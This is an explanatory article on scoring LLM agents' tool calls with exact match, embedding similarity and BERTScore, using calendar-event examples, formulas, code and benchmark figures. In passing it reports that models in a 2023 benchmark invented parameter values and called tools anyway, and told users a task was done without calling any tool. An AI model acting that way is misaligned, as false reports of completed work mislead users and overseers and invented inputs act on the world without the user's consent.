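# Scoring the tool calls of LLM agents with semantic similarity and BERTScore

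## What a tool call contains and how it can be compared with a reference

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acts by calling tools, for example to search a database, send an email or add a meeting to a calendar. People who build or buy agents want to know how often these calls are right. A common way to find out is to write down the correct call for each of many tasks, run the agent on the same tasks and compare its calls with the correct ones. But part of a call is ordinary language, which can express the same meaning in many ways. For that part, evaluators have borrowed scores from research on text generation. Semantic similarity scores estimate how close two texts are in meaning by comparing their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them. BERTScore does something similar token by token, where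 a token is a word or part of one.

### From a request to a result

Researchers do not agree on what an agent is. According to *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), OpenAI stresses that the system works independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. This disagreement matters little for scoring tool calls, which only requires that the model can decide to call a tool and fill in its inputs.

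A tool is a function outside the model, and the model knows it only through a written definition. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting models to tools, and under its specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a definition contains a unique name, a description in plain language and an input schema. The schema is a machine-readable list of the tool's parameters, that is, its named inputs, with the type of each and a note of which ones the caller must supply. A definition can also carry an output schema, which fixes the structure of what comes back. A calendar tool called create_event, the example throughout, could have this definition:

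```json
{
  "name": "create_event",
  "description": "Add an event to the calendar and invite the attendees",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "title":     { "type": "string" },
      "start":     { "type": "string", "description": "Local date and time" },
      "duration":  { "type": "integer", "description": "Minutes" },
      "attendees": { "type": "array", "items": { "type": "string" },
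                     "description": "Email addresses" },
      "notes":     { "type": "string", "description": "Message to attendees" }
    },
    "required": ["title", "start", "duration"]
  }
}
```

Suppose a user asks the agent to set up a one-hour budget review with Anna Schmidt on Monday 14 December 2026 at 2 pm, and to tell her to bring the revised Q4 figures. The client, the program that runs the model, has already fetched the list of tools from a server and shown their definitions to the model. The model selects create_event and writes a value, called an argument, for each parameter it fills. It may first have to get Anna's address from a contacts tool. The client sends the tool's name and the arguments to the server. The server creates the event and returns a result as text, structured data or both, which the client passes to the model. The model then writes its reply to the user.

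The tool output is what the server returned. The agent's reply is a separate text that can be wrong about the output or omit part of it.

Calls can also fail. Under the Model Context Protocol, the server returns a protocol error if the model names a tool that does not exist. If the tool exists but cannot work with a value, such as a date in the past, the server returns an ordinary result with an error flag and an explanation, so that the model can correct the value and try again.

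To score the agent's call, an evaluator needs a reference call, the one that an annotator or a script has recorded as correct for the task:

```json
{
  "name": "create_event",
  "arguments": {
    "title": "Budget review",
    "start": "2026-12-14T14:00",
    "duration": 60,
    "attendees": ["anna.schmidt@example.com"],
    "notes": "Bring the revised Q4 figures"
  }
}
```

Using a single reference assumes that only one call is correct, and annotators sometimes have to edit the data to make that true. *ComplexFuncBench* (Zhong, Du and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 travel-booking tasks built on live functions from Booking.com. A search for New York City could return several location IDs, such as those for downtown and the airports, and any of them might work in the next call. The annotators deleted all but one from the recorded response. They also removed tools with overlapping functions,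 so that no task had two equally good routes. Without such cleaning, an evaluation will fail some agents for taking a different correct path, whichever score it uses.

### What an evaluator may be asking

Judging whether a tool call was right involves several questions. In *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025) order them by the decisions the agent has to make: whether to call a tool, which tool to pick, which parameters to fill and what values to give them. Once the tool has run, an evaluator can also ask whether the output was right and whether the agent used it properly.

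The comparison should first check whether a call was needed, because a mistake there makes the rest of the comparison meaningless. *PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese-language benchmark of 3,000 tasks, therefore lets the reference be "no call". This is the correct answer when the user's request needs no tool, the available tool does something else, or the user hasn't given enough information to fill the required parameters. For example, if a user says "I want to create an event" without giving a time, the agent should ask for one. In *ToolTalk*, an early benchmark that includes calendar tools, Farn and Shin (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often invented plausible values in that situation and called the tool anyway.

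A check on parameter values alone can miss many of the failures they counted. Of the 50 turns on which GPT-4 failed, 32% were premature calls of this kind and 42% came from faulty planning, such as leaving out a tool or using the wrong one. The other 26% were calls to the right tool with wrong or missing arguments. The models date from 2023, and the mix of errors also depends on the tasks. Zhong and colleagues, whose tasks require the model to infer values from earlier outputs, traced a significant portion of the errors to wrong parameter values.

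Benchmarks differ in how far they separate these questions. According to Lassiter and Bent, MultiCAT-Bench's accuracy score counts a response as correct if the agent rightly made no call, or if every tool and every parameter matched the reference. The benchmark also scores tool names and arguments separately. *JTPRO* (2026) scores parameter values only in cases where the agent picked the correct tool. This is sensible because the arguments of a different tool have nothing to match, but an agent can then earn a high parameter score while often choosing the wrong tool, so the parameter score should be reported together with the score for tool selection.

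The question about the output is worth asking separately because a correct call can return a wrong or empty result if the service behind the tool is down. Two different calls can also return the same output. Zhong and colleagues give the example of two hotel searches for New York, one that sets the number of adults to 1 and one that omits this parameter, which defaults to 1.

Correct tool calls do not guarantee that the agent will report their output well. In the same benchmark, a model judge rated each final reply from 0 to 2 for completeness. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished almost the same share of tasks with correct calls (60.5% and 61.0%), but GPT-4o's replies averaged 1.66 and Claude's 1.84. Farn and Shin saw models tell the user that a task was done without having called any tool.

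A text-similarity score helps with only part of this list. It can estimate whether a free-text parameter value or the agent's reply means the same as the reference. It can do the same for a tool output if the output is text and someone has recorded what it should have been. Whether a call was needed is a yes-or-no question, and a tool name either matches the reference or does not. A published score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which text it was computed on. For instance, *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024) evaluates function names and parameters with F1, which combines the share of reference items the model produced with the share of its own items that were correct. It reports BERTScore for the written responses in a dialogue dataset, so a high BERTScore there is not evidence about the calls.

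### Four ways to compare, and why exact match is not enough

Exact match passes a value only if it is identical to the reference value, sometimes after a script normalizes case, spacing or format. Text similarity scores how close the two values are, and the evaluator passes any value that scores above a chosen threshold. Execution runs both calls and compares what they return or change. A model judge is a language model instructed to decide whether the two are equivalent. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025), for example, instructs its judge to check the meaning of the argument values and not their format.

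Evaluators often cannot run the real tool to check a call. *JTPRO* lists security constraints, access controls, rate limits and systems that behave differently from one run to the next as reasons. Evaluators must then compare the calls as written, and exact match is the strictest way to do this and takes the least computation.

On free text it breaks down at once. Take two versions of the note to Anna:

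- "Bring the revised Q4 figures"
- "Please bring along the updated fourth-quarter numbers"

Anna would bring the same spreadsheet after reading either version of the message, but exact match marks the second version as wrong. Lower-casing the text and stripping punctuation don't help, because the two versions share only the words "bring" and "the". Even very short strings can have this problem, as in Zhong and colleagues' example of "NY" and "New York". Listing the accepted variants in advance works for city names, but it is impractical for a message that an agent can phrase in thousands of ways.

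Many benchmarks therefore mix methods. *From Text to Voice* (2026), following an earlier benchmark called Confetti, uses exact match for the tool name and all non-string values, and scores string values with AlignScore, a trained text-comparison model. But JSON, the data format of the calls above, has no date type, so the start time of create_event is a string, as are the notes and each email address. A rule based on data type would score all of them as text.

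### Six candidates for one call

Each candidate below differs from the reference call in one parameter. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) builds its test set in the same way. It uses 2,334 correct calls for financial queries and 2,334 wrong ones, each made by applying a rule that changes one argument of a correct call.

| Candidate | What the agent wrote | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | notes: "Please bring along the updated fourth-quarter numbers" | Yes |
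| B | start: 2026-12-15T14:00 | No, one day late |
| C | attendees: anna.schmitt@example.com | No, a different address |
| D | notes: "Do not bring the revised Q4 figures" | No, the opposite instruction |
| E | notes omitted | No, the user asked for the message |
| F | start: "14 Dec 2026, 2 pm" | Right moment; the call is correct only if the tool can read it |

A and D show why counting shared words is a poor substitute for comparing meanings. *UniToolCall* (2026) counts a prediction as a "semantic match" when its ROUGE-L score against the reference is at least 0.7. ROUGE-L rewards words that appear in both texts in the same order. D contains all five words of the reference plus two more, so it passes with 0.83 in the balanced F1 version of the score, even though it is wrong. A is right but fails with about 0.3. Embedding-based scores are meant largely to fix the failure on A, but they may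 not give D a low score.

B and C each change a single character, which a person reading quickly might miss. The change means that Anna gets an invitation for the wrong day, or that someone else gets it and Anna gets nothing. Farn and Shin treat tools that act on the world separately from tools that only look things up because not every action can be undone.

Scoring E requires a rule for optional parameters, because notes is optional and a call without it is valid. Farn and Shin give a workable one, which they illustrate with the description of a calendar event. If the reference has a value for an optional parameter, the agent's value must match it. If the reference has none, the agent may write anything there or leave it out. The user asked for Anna to get the message, so the reference has a value for notes and E fails.

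B, C, D and E also satisfy the schema, and create_event would carry out each of them and report success. Xu and colleagues warn that a call can have a valid structure and run successfully without matching what the user meant.

Only candidate F, whose value is right, might draw an error message. A schema that asks only for a string accepts it. Adding the keyword "format" with the value "date-time" does not change this by default, because according to JSON Schema's *Type-specific Keywords* the keyword is then an annotation with no effect on validation. Enforcing the format would reject F, but it would also reject the reference call. The internet standard for timestamps, *Date and Time on the Internet* (Klyne and Newman, 2002), requires seconds and an offset from universal time, and 2026-12-14T14:00 has neither. The tool's documentation therefore has to specify which form the tool accepts, and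 a phrase like "Local date and time" does not.

Existing practice differs on whether a different date format counts as an error. The Model Context Protocol gives a date in the wrong format as an example of an input error. The checker in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) treats different date formats as equivalent, but it compares final answers, which no tool has to parse. If the evaluator knows which formats create_event can parse, that determines whether F passes. If nobody knows, recording value and format as separate results, as *Agent Seer* (2026) does among its six sub-scores for arguments, is better than giving F a single pass or fail. This leniency covers only notation, so it doesn't excuse an agent that writes 2 pm as "2:00" where the tool expects "14:00", an error that Farn and Shin observed, because the tool would read that as 2 am.

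## How embedding similarity and BERTScore are computed

Evaluators use embeddings to compare free text, such as two differently worded notes to Anna, because a list of accepted formats can't determine whether the notes ask for the same thing. There are two main methods. Semantic textual similarity (STS) reduces each text to a single embedding and compares the two. BERTScore keeps a separate embedding for every token, matches tokens across the two texts and averages the similarity scores of the matches.

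### One embedding per text

To compute STS, the evaluator passes the candidate and the reference separately through an encoder, a language model that outputs embeddings instead of new text. The encoder splits each text into tokens and computes an embedding for every token. A pooling step then merges these into one embedding for the whole text, usually by averaging them. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two results:

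$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Here *u* is the candidate's embedding and *v* is the reference's. The numerator is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. Dividing by the lengths of the embeddings leaves only their directions, so the score runs from -1 to 1. Some encoders output embeddings of length 1, and for these the numerator already equals the cosine.

The Python library Sentence Transformers does all of this in a few lines:

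```python
from sentence_transformers import SentenceTransformer

model = SentenceTransformer("sentence-transformers/all-mpnet-base-v2")
reference = model.encode(["Bring the revised Q4 figures"])
candidate = model.encode(["Please bring along the updated fourth-quarter numbers"])
print(model.similarity(candidate, reference))
```

Sentence Transformers' *Semantic Textual Similarity* gives example similarity scores from a small encoder. "The new movie is awesome" scores 0.89 with "The new movie is so great" and -0.05 with "A woman watches TV". "The cat sits outside" and "The dog plays in the garden" score 0.28.

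That last value shows that a negative score can mean two sentences are merely unrelated, as a movie review and a woman watching TV are. *SEMSCORE* (Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024), which uses the same procedure to grade chatbot answers, instead interprets negative values as implying opposite meanings. An evaluator also should not expect a negative score for "Do not bring the revised Q4 figures", because it shares its topic and nearly all its words with the reference.

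The encoder has to be trained for comparing texts. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) showed this in *Sentence-BERT* with BERT, a language model from 2018. They used seven datasets in which people had rated how closely pairs of sentences were related, on a scale from 0 to 5. When they averaged BERT's token embeddings, the cosines had a mean rank correlation of 0.55 with the ratings. Averaging embeddings from GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same embedding in every sentence, raised the correlation to 0.61.

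Sentence-BERT then trained BERT further on about a million sentence pairs. Two copies of BERT with identical weights each encoded one sentence of a pair, and a small classifier predicted from the two embeddings whether the sentences agreed, contradicted each other or did neither. Training adjusted BERT's weights to make the embeddings more useful for this prediction. Afterwards the correlation was about 0.75 for the smaller version and 0.77 for the larger one. The encoder in the code above, all-mpnet-base-v2, was trained in a similar way on a billion sentence pairs.

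Encoding the texts separately saves a lot of computation because an evaluator can embed each reference once and reuse the embedding for every agent. Reimers and Gurevych estimated that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes 65 hours if BERT processes each pair together, and about 5 seconds with separate embeddings.

The drawback is that one embedding must hold everything about a text that a later comparison might need. In a test on arguments about topics absent from the training data, similarity scores from separate embeddings had a correlation with human ratings about 7 points lower than scores from a BERT model that read both arguments together. Reimers and Gurevych point out that a model reading both texts together can compare them word by word.

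### One embedding per token

BERTScore also encodes the texts separately, but it does compare them word by word. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, developed it for machine translation and image captions. The computation has five steps:

1. Split both texts into tokens. Common words usually stay whole, while rare ones break into several pieces.
2. Run each text through a language model and take an embedding for every token. The embedding depends on the surrounding words, so "book" in "book two seats" gets a different one from "book" in "read a book".
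3. Remove the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Then compute the cosine between every reference token and every candidate token, which gives a table called the similarity matrix.
4. For each token, find the most similar token in the other text and keep that value.
5. Average the kept values over the reference tokens to get recall and over the candidate tokens to get precision. Combine the two into F1.

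Step 2 requires choosing a layer, because the model processes text in a stack of layers and each one outputs its own embeddings. Zhang and colleagues found that scores from the final layer's embeddings matched human ratings markedly less well than scores from the layers before it. For RoBERTa-large, the default model for English, they chose layer 17 of 24 because it did best on a set of translations from 2016. They therefore tuned this setting to translation, although they didn't train the metric on human ratings.

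With *x* for the reference, *x̂* for the candidate, |*x*| for the number of tokens in *x*, and *s* for the similarity matrix, with a row *i* for each reference token and a column *j* for each candidate token, the formulas are:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i \max_j s_{ij}}{|x|} \qquad P = \frac{\sum_j \max_i s_{ij}}{|\hat{x}|} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose a ticketing tool has a free-text parameter called request. The reference value is "book two seats" and the agent writes "reserve two seats now". The similarities in this matrix are assumed, to keep the arithmetic simple:

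| Reference ↓ / Candidate → | reserve | two | seats | now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| book | **0.80** | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| two | 0.50 | **0.97** | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| seats | 0.62 | 0.57 | **0.96** | **0.55** |

Recall is the average of the highest values in each row. These are 0.80 for "book", 0.97 for "two" and 0.96 for "seats", so recall is 2.73 / 3 = 0.91. Precision is the average of the highest values in each column. The first three are the same as for the rows, and the highest value for "now" is 0.55, so precision is 3.28 / 4 = 0.82. F1 is 2 × 0.91 × 0.82 / (0.91 + 0.82), or about 0.863.

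"Now" has no counterpart in the reference, but it still gets 0.55 from its best match, "seats", which is also the match for the candidate's own "seats". This can happen because greedy matching pairs each token with its best match, even if that match is already paired with another token. Zhang and colleagues also tried finding the best overall assignment between the two texts, but it brought no consistent improvement.

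### Precision and recall within a single value

Low precision indicates that the agent added something, and low recall indicates that it left something out. For example, the reference message to Anna is "Bring the revised Q4 figures". If the agent writes "Bring the revised Q4 figures and your laptop", every reference token still has a close match and recall stays high, but the last three words lower precision. If it writes only "Bring the figures", precision stays high, but recall drops because "revised" and "Q4" have no good match. Replacing a word lowers both scores, though perhaps only slightly if the model gives the two words similar embeddings.

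BERTScore precision and recall are averages of similarities, so a precision of 0.82 doesn't mean that 82% of the words are right. They also differ from the precision and recall of a set of calls, which are computed by counting matches. If the reference for a task lists five calls and the agent makes four, three of which match, the precision of the set is 3/4 and its recall is 3/5. *Granite-Function Calling Model* reports F1 based on such counts for function names and parameters. A results table with an "F1" column should state whether the scores come from BERTScore or from counting matches.

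A parameter the agent left out has no tokens to compare. Until version 0.3.10, the original BERTScore software could give an empty candidate a recall above zero, according to the release notes in PyPI's *BERTScore*. Handling missing values by rule before computing any similarity is safer.

### Giving rare words more weight

A plain average counts "the" as much as "Q4". Inverse document frequency (idf) weighting gives more weight to tokens that occur in few of the references. If *n* of the *M* references contain the token *w*, its weight is

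$$\mathrm{idf}(w) = -\log \frac{n}{M}$$

and recall becomes a weighted average:

$$R_{\mathrm{idf}} = \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{idf}(x_i)\, \max_j s_{ij}}{\sum_i \mathrm{idf}(x_i)}$$

Precision works the same way over the candidate's tokens. A token that occurs in no reference would have an infinite weight, so implementations add 1 to both counts. The package modern-bert-score, which runs BERTScore on newer models, uses the formula log((*M* + 1) / (*n* + 1)) (*Source code for modern_bert_score.bert_score*). With this formula, a token that every reference contains has a weight of zero and doesn't count toward the score.

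Suppose the ticketing test has 100 references, of which 60 contain "book", 10 contain "two" and 80 contain "seats", while none contains "reserve" or "now". "Two" then gets about three quarters of the weight in recall, which rises from 0.91 to 0.94. This is sensible for a booking, where the number of seats matters more than the verb. But precision falls from 0.82 to 0.74, because "reserve" and "now" get the highest weights when no reference contains them. A harmless synonym can therefore count for more than a number.

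In Zhang and colleagues' translation tests, idf weighting helped only sometimes and only a little, and they left it out of most of their experiments. According to the package page on PyPI, the weights become unreliable when there are few references. References are often scarce for tool calls, since a benchmark may contain only a few dozen for any one free-text parameter.

### Rescaling, and which settings to report

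BERTScore can in theory range from -1 to 1, but in practice the values cluster near the top. *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines* (Zhang, Kishore and Wu) reports that scores computed with RoBERTa-large often lie between 0.85 and 0.95. A score of 0.86 may therefore look like a good match when it is near the bottom of the usual range.

Their remedy is to measure what the score would be for texts that have nothing to do with each other. They paired up random sentences from a large collection of web text, computed BERTScore for every pair and took the average as the baseline *b*. A score *X* then becomes

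$$\hat{X} = \frac{X - b}{1 - b}$$

so that 0 corresponds to the average random pair and 1 to a perfect match. If the baseline in the ticketing example is 0.80, again an assumed figure, the F1 of 0.863 becomes 0.063 / 0.20, or about 0.31. For comparison, the default English model has a baseline of about 0.83, judging by an example in the package documentation where an F1 of 0.959 turns into 0.759.

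Rescaling widens the differences between candidates without changing their order. A second candidate with a raw F1 of 0.90 would have a rescaled score of 0.50, still above the first candidate's 0.31. Correlations with human ratings also stay the same. A cut-off, however, has to be rescaled with the same formula. With this baseline, a raw cut-off of 0.85 becomes 0.25.

Computing F1 from rescaled precision and recall gives a different result from rescaling the raw F1, and it can change how candidates rank. In the example, with a baseline of 0.80 for both, the rescaled precision and recall are 0.10 and 0.55. Their F1 is 0.17, whereas rescaling the raw F1 with the same baseline gives 0.31. A candidate with raw precision and recall of 0.85 would score 0.25 and rank above the example if F1 were computed from the rescaled values, although its raw F1 is lower. The software therefore computes F1 from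 the raw values and rescales it with a separate baseline.

The standard baselines may also be too low for tool calls. Two notes to colleagues about different meetings probably resemble each other more than two random sentences from the web, so a wrong note can score well above 0. Both modern-bert-score and the original package accept a custom baseline, which an evaluator could compute by pairing each reference value with the value of the same parameter from a different task.

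In the original package, a complete call looks like this:

```python
from bert_score import score

P, R, F1 = score(
    ["reserve two seats now"],   # candidates
    ["book two seats"],          # references
    lang="en", rescale_with_baseline=True,
)
```

BERTScores computed with different settings are not comparable. RoBERTa-large is the default for English, but the developers recommend deberta-xlarge-mnli because its scores agree better with human ratings. Even a different tokenizer version changes the result. The package therefore prints a code with every result that records the model, layer, weighting, software versions and any rescaling. Under the default settings for English, the code begins with `roberta-large_L17_no-idf`. A published BERTScore without this information is hard to reproduce. Reporting an STS score requires less detail, but a report should at least name the encoder.

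Whitespace and text length can easily affect BERTScore on tool data. RoBERTa turns runs of spaces into extra tokens, so an indented JSON object can get a different score from the same object on one line. Models such as BERT and RoBERTa accept at most 510 tokens of a text. The BERTScore package cuts off the rest, so an error beyond that point has no effect on the score.

If a task has several acceptable references, the package scores the candidate against each one and returns the result for the closest. The references can therefore cover some of the accepted wordings of a note without listing them all.

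### Evidence from translations, captions and chatbot answers

The original tests of these scores used text that people read (translations, image captions, shortened passages and chatbot answers), not tool calls. This matters because a tool acts on whatever value it receives, whereas a reader can still give a good grade to a translation with one small mistake.

Zhang and colleagues ran their main test on translations from the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which human raters had scored. They measured how well BERTScore's ordering of pairs of translations matched the raters' using the Kendall correlation, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For single segments translated from German to English, the correlation was 0.550 for BERTScore's F1 and 0.415 for BLEU, the standard metric at the time, which counts shared words and short phrases.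 Ignoring ties, BERTScore matched the raters' order on about 78% of pairs and BLEU on about 71%.

BERTScore's F1 correlated better with human judgments than BLEU did in all 14 translation directions. Among the directions into English, its correlation was highest for German and only 0.264 for Chinese, where BLEU's was 0.178. BERTScore's performance also dropped less than that of the older metrics on sentence pairs made deliberately misleading by swapping words.

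The same research contains a warning about which of the three BERTScore values to use:

| Test | Correlation | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translations, single segments | Kendall | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.550 |
| Image captions, averages for 12 systems | Pearson | -0.105 | 0.888 | 0.322 |
| Shortened texts, rated for meaning | Pearson | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Shortened texts, rated for grammar | Pearson | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

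For translation, the choice between precision, recall and F1 hardly matters. On image captions from a 2015 competition based on the COCO collection, recall correlated strongly with human judgments, F1 weakly and precision not at all. With idf weighting, the correlation for recall reached 0.917. One plausible reason is that a correct caption can mention something in the picture that none of the roughly five reference captions mention, which lowers its precision. Only 12 systems were compared, so the exact figures are not very certain, but the gap between recall and precision is large.

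Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 for translation. For a tool parameter, the choice among precision, recall and F1 depends on whether extra words would do harm. Extra words in a search query may be harmless, and recall is then the more informative score. In a message to a client, an invented promise is a serious error, and an evaluator who looks only at recall could miss it.

Aynetdinov and Akbik ran the comparison on text closer to what agents write. They used 252 requests, ranging from ideas for blog posts to coding and logic problems, each with an answer written by a human expert. Human raters graded the answers of 12 language models from A to D. The answer "Thank goodness you arrived without any issues" got an A, although its ROUGE-L score against the expert's "Glad you made it safe and sound" was only 0.143.

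The researchers averaged the grades and the scores for each model and compared the resulting rankings. The Kendall correlation with the human ranking was 0.879 for STS, 0.848 for BERTScore, 0.788 for ROUGE-L and lower for BLEU. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so STS ordered four pairs wrongly, BERTScore five and ROUGE-L seven, and the one-pair difference between STS and BERTScore is no reason to prefer STS.

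The method for turning the encoder's output into a single embedding made a bigger difference. With the same model as BERTScore, STS had a correlation of 0.870 when the researchers averaged the token embeddings and 0.756 when they used only the embedding of a special token at the start of the text.

These are correlations between averages. Over 252 answers, scores that are too high and too low can cancel out, leaving the models in the right order. The result gives some support for using the scores to compare which of two agents writes better messages, but much weaker support for using them to pass or fail a single call.

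Translation researchers have since developed metrics that they train on human ratings. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, describe BERTScore as still widely used although newer metrics have superseded it. But BERTScore outscored most of the trained metrics in the 2025 WMT comparison, which Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. They measured how accurately each metric ordered translations of the same passage, averaged over 14 language pairs. This accuracy is on a different scale from the Kendall correlations of 2018. BERTScore reached 0.553, but chrF, which just counts shared sequences of characters, reached 0.554 and BLEU 0.543, so most of BERTScore's earlier lead over simple overlap metrics had gone.

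GPT-4.1, which the organizers used as a model judge, scored only 0.489 on this task, but it was better than BERTScore at ranking whole translation systems (0.849 against 0.770). Lavie and colleagues call the older metrics' strong results surprising and suggest that longer and more difficult source texts may partly explain them. The judge was also at a disadvantage because it was not given the reference translation, whereas an evaluator of tool calls can give the judge the reference call.

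## Scoring the parameters of a call

A translation metric compares one text with another. A tool call has a name and several parameters with different kinds of values, and a task may need more than one call. An evaluator therefore has to decide what to compare with what before computing any similarity. The procedure has six steps:

1. Pair each call the agent made with a reference call.
2. Check that the tool names match. If they don't, the call fails.
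3. Line up the parameters by name.
4. Compare each pair of values with a method that suits the parameter.
5. Apply a rule for parameters that only one of the two calls contains.
6. Combine the results into a score for the call and then for the task.

### Pairing the calls

Suppose a user asks for two events, a budget review and a team lunch, and the agent creates the lunch first. Comparing its calls with the reference calls in order would mark both as wrong, even though both are correct. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) pairs calls greedily by tool name, which works as long as each tool appears once. Here both calls use create_event, so the tool name isn't enough to match each call to its reference.

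Farn and Shin instead check each reference call against all of the agent's calls until one matches in full, so the order of the calls doesn't matter. But a call that schedules a budget review on the wrong day matches no reference call, so the error counts as both a missing call and an extra one.

A third method scores every possible pair and chooses the one-to-one assignment with the highest total, usually with the Hungarian algorithm. Suppose the agent's first call has a similarity of 0.90 with the review and 0.85 with the lunch, while its second call has 0.80 with the review and 0.20 with the lunch. Taking the best pair first gives 0.90 + 0.20 = 1.10. The other assignment gives 0.85 + 0.80 = 1.65, so the algorithm chooses that one. *HIDIFFTIR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs calls this way to compute a training reward. Its similarity measure depends on the tool name, the parameter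 names and the values, and an unpaired call scores zero.

An unnecessary search does little harm, but an unnecessary invitation reaches someone, so Farn and Shin count an "incorrect action" whenever a call that changes something runs without an error and matches no reference call. If the agent books the review for 15 December and then again for the 14th, it has made every reference call, but Anna now has two invitations. Half of the agent's actions are incorrect, and the conversation rightly fails.

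A scorer should compare tool names exactly, since the model has received the correct spelling in the tool's definition. *UniToolCall* instead lower-cases names and removes punctuation and digits, so that "uber.ride" equals "uber_ride". This rule would also treat send_v1 and send_v2, two versions of a tool, as equal.

### Missing, extra and misnamed parameters

Once the calls are paired, the evaluator can score parameter names and values separately. *Small Models, Big Tasks* (2025) computes F1 on the parameter names and then checks the values of the parameters whose names match. Candidate E, which leaves out the notes, has four of the five reference names and no others, so its precision on names is 1, its recall 0.8 and its F1 0.89. All four of its values are right, so its value score is perfect and the omission shows only in the name score.

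A misnamed parameter is more serious than a misspelling in a text, because the tool has no input of that name. *GenTool* (2025) scores a parameter's value as 0 if the name is wrong, whatever the value is. *Agent Seer* uses a model judge with similar penalties. A wrong name or a missing required parameter sets the scores for value, type and format to zero, and a wrong value also lowers the scores for type, format and relevance. If value, type, format and relevance all score zero, the mean of the six sub-scores falls to 0.33. The penalties prevent a wrong date from earning most of the marks for being well formatted. However, a low format score may then reflect only a wrong value.

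For extra parameters, *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* uses a simple formula. With *m* for the number of reference arguments the call matches, *n* for the number of reference arguments and *e* for the number of extra ones, the argument score of a call is

$$\frac{m}{n} \times \max(0,\ 1 - 0.25\,e)$$

A call that matches all five reference arguments and adds one more scores 0.75. Candidate B with one extra argument would score 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and four extra arguments reduce any call's score to zero. If the reference call has no arguments, the formula doesn't apply, and a call that supplies any scores 0.5.

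Under Farn and Shin's rule, by contrast, an optional parameter that the reference leaves out has no effect on the score. Neither rule suits every parameter. In the hotel search that sets the number of adults to its default of 1, the extra value changes nothing, so a deduction of 0.25 is unfair. But if the user gave no message for Anna and the agent wrote one, she would receive an invented instruction, and the call would lose no points under Farn and Shin's rule. The evaluator can avoid both problems by marking the optional parameters for which an unrequested value does harm.

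### A comparison for each value

Since the start time, the email addresses and the notes are all strings, the choice of comparison should depend on what the parameter means and not on its data type:

| Parameter | Comparison |
|---|---|
| title | Text similarity |
| start | Convert both values to a date and time, then exact match |
| duration | Exact match of the numbers |
| attendees | Same set of addresses in any order, each an exact match after lower-casing |
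| notes | Text similarity, with 0 for a missing value |

Farn and Shin likewise compare an email's recipients as a set. Xu and colleagues instruct a model to judge the values against the reference alone.

Normalization also has to suit the parameter. *UniToolCall* removes punctuation, articles and spaces from strings, so "A black cat" and "blackcat" become identical. This is reasonable for a search term, but it would also make the email addresses anna.schmidt@example.com and annaschmidt@example.com identical, and they may belong to different people.

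A similarity score based on characters would make matters worse. *GenTool* scores values with the normalized Levenshtein distance, which is based on the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. If the similarity is 1 minus this number divided by the length of the longer string, candidate C's wrong address gets 0.96 because it differs in one of 24 characters, and candidate B's wrong start time gets 0.94 because it differs in one of 16. Candidate A's correctly reworded message gets at most 0.53 because it is nearly twice as long as the reference.

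The six candidates get the following scores under the comparisons in the table. Each field scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

| Candidate | Field that differs | Result for this field | Mean of five fields | Call passes if every field must pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reworded notes | notes | Passes if the similarity is above the threshold | 1.0 or 0.8 | Depends on the threshold |
| B, one day late | start | Fails | 0.8 | No |
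| C, different address | attendees | Fails | 0.8 | No |
| D, opposite instruction | notes | May pass, wrongly | 1.0 or 0.8 | Depends on the threshold |
| E, notes omitted | notes | Fails | 0.8 | No |
| F, other date format | start | Passes if the tool can read the format | 1.0 or 0.8 | Depends on the tool |

No embedding is needed to fail B, C and E. Only A and D depend on text similarity, and the score is useful only if it ranks A above D.

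The table also shows why a call shouldn't pass or fail on its mean score. The call that invites a stranger has a mean of 0.8, so it would pass at a threshold of 0.7. Requiring every field to pass avoids this. The mean is still useful for finding which parameters an agent tends to get wrong.

Scoring whole tasks is much stricter than scoring single calls. In Farn and Shin's test, a conversation succeeds only if the agent makes every reference call and takes no incorrect action. On the 50 harder conversations, GPT-4 made 79.0% of the reference calls but succeeded in 50.0% of the conversations. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 69.7% and 26.0%. These models date from 2023, but any agent will show a similar gap because errors add up across calls. If three independent calls are each right 79% of the time, all three are right 49% of the time. A report should therefore include the success rate for whole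 tasks alongside the score for single calls.

### Scoring the whole call as one text

An evaluator could skip most of these steps by writing each call as a single JSON string and computing one similarity score. But most of the string is the same in any two calls to the same tool, so an error has less effect on the score.

Suppose a call has 40 tokens and the agent gets one of them wrong. If 39 tokens match at 1.0 and the wrong one has a best match of 0.6, the BERTScore is

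$$\frac{39 \times 1.0 + 0.6}{40} = 0.99$$

If the wrong token is the entire value of its parameter, scoring that value alone gives 0.6. Real scores differ a little, because a changed token also affects the embeddings of its neighbors. Rescaling does not solve the problem either, because with the default English baseline of about 0.83, the 0.99 only drops to 0.94.

Dilution also grows with the length of the call. The same error lowers the score by 0.04 in a call of 10 tokens, 0.01 in one of 40 and 0.002 in one of 200. A single threshold is therefore stricter for tools with few parameters than for tools with many.

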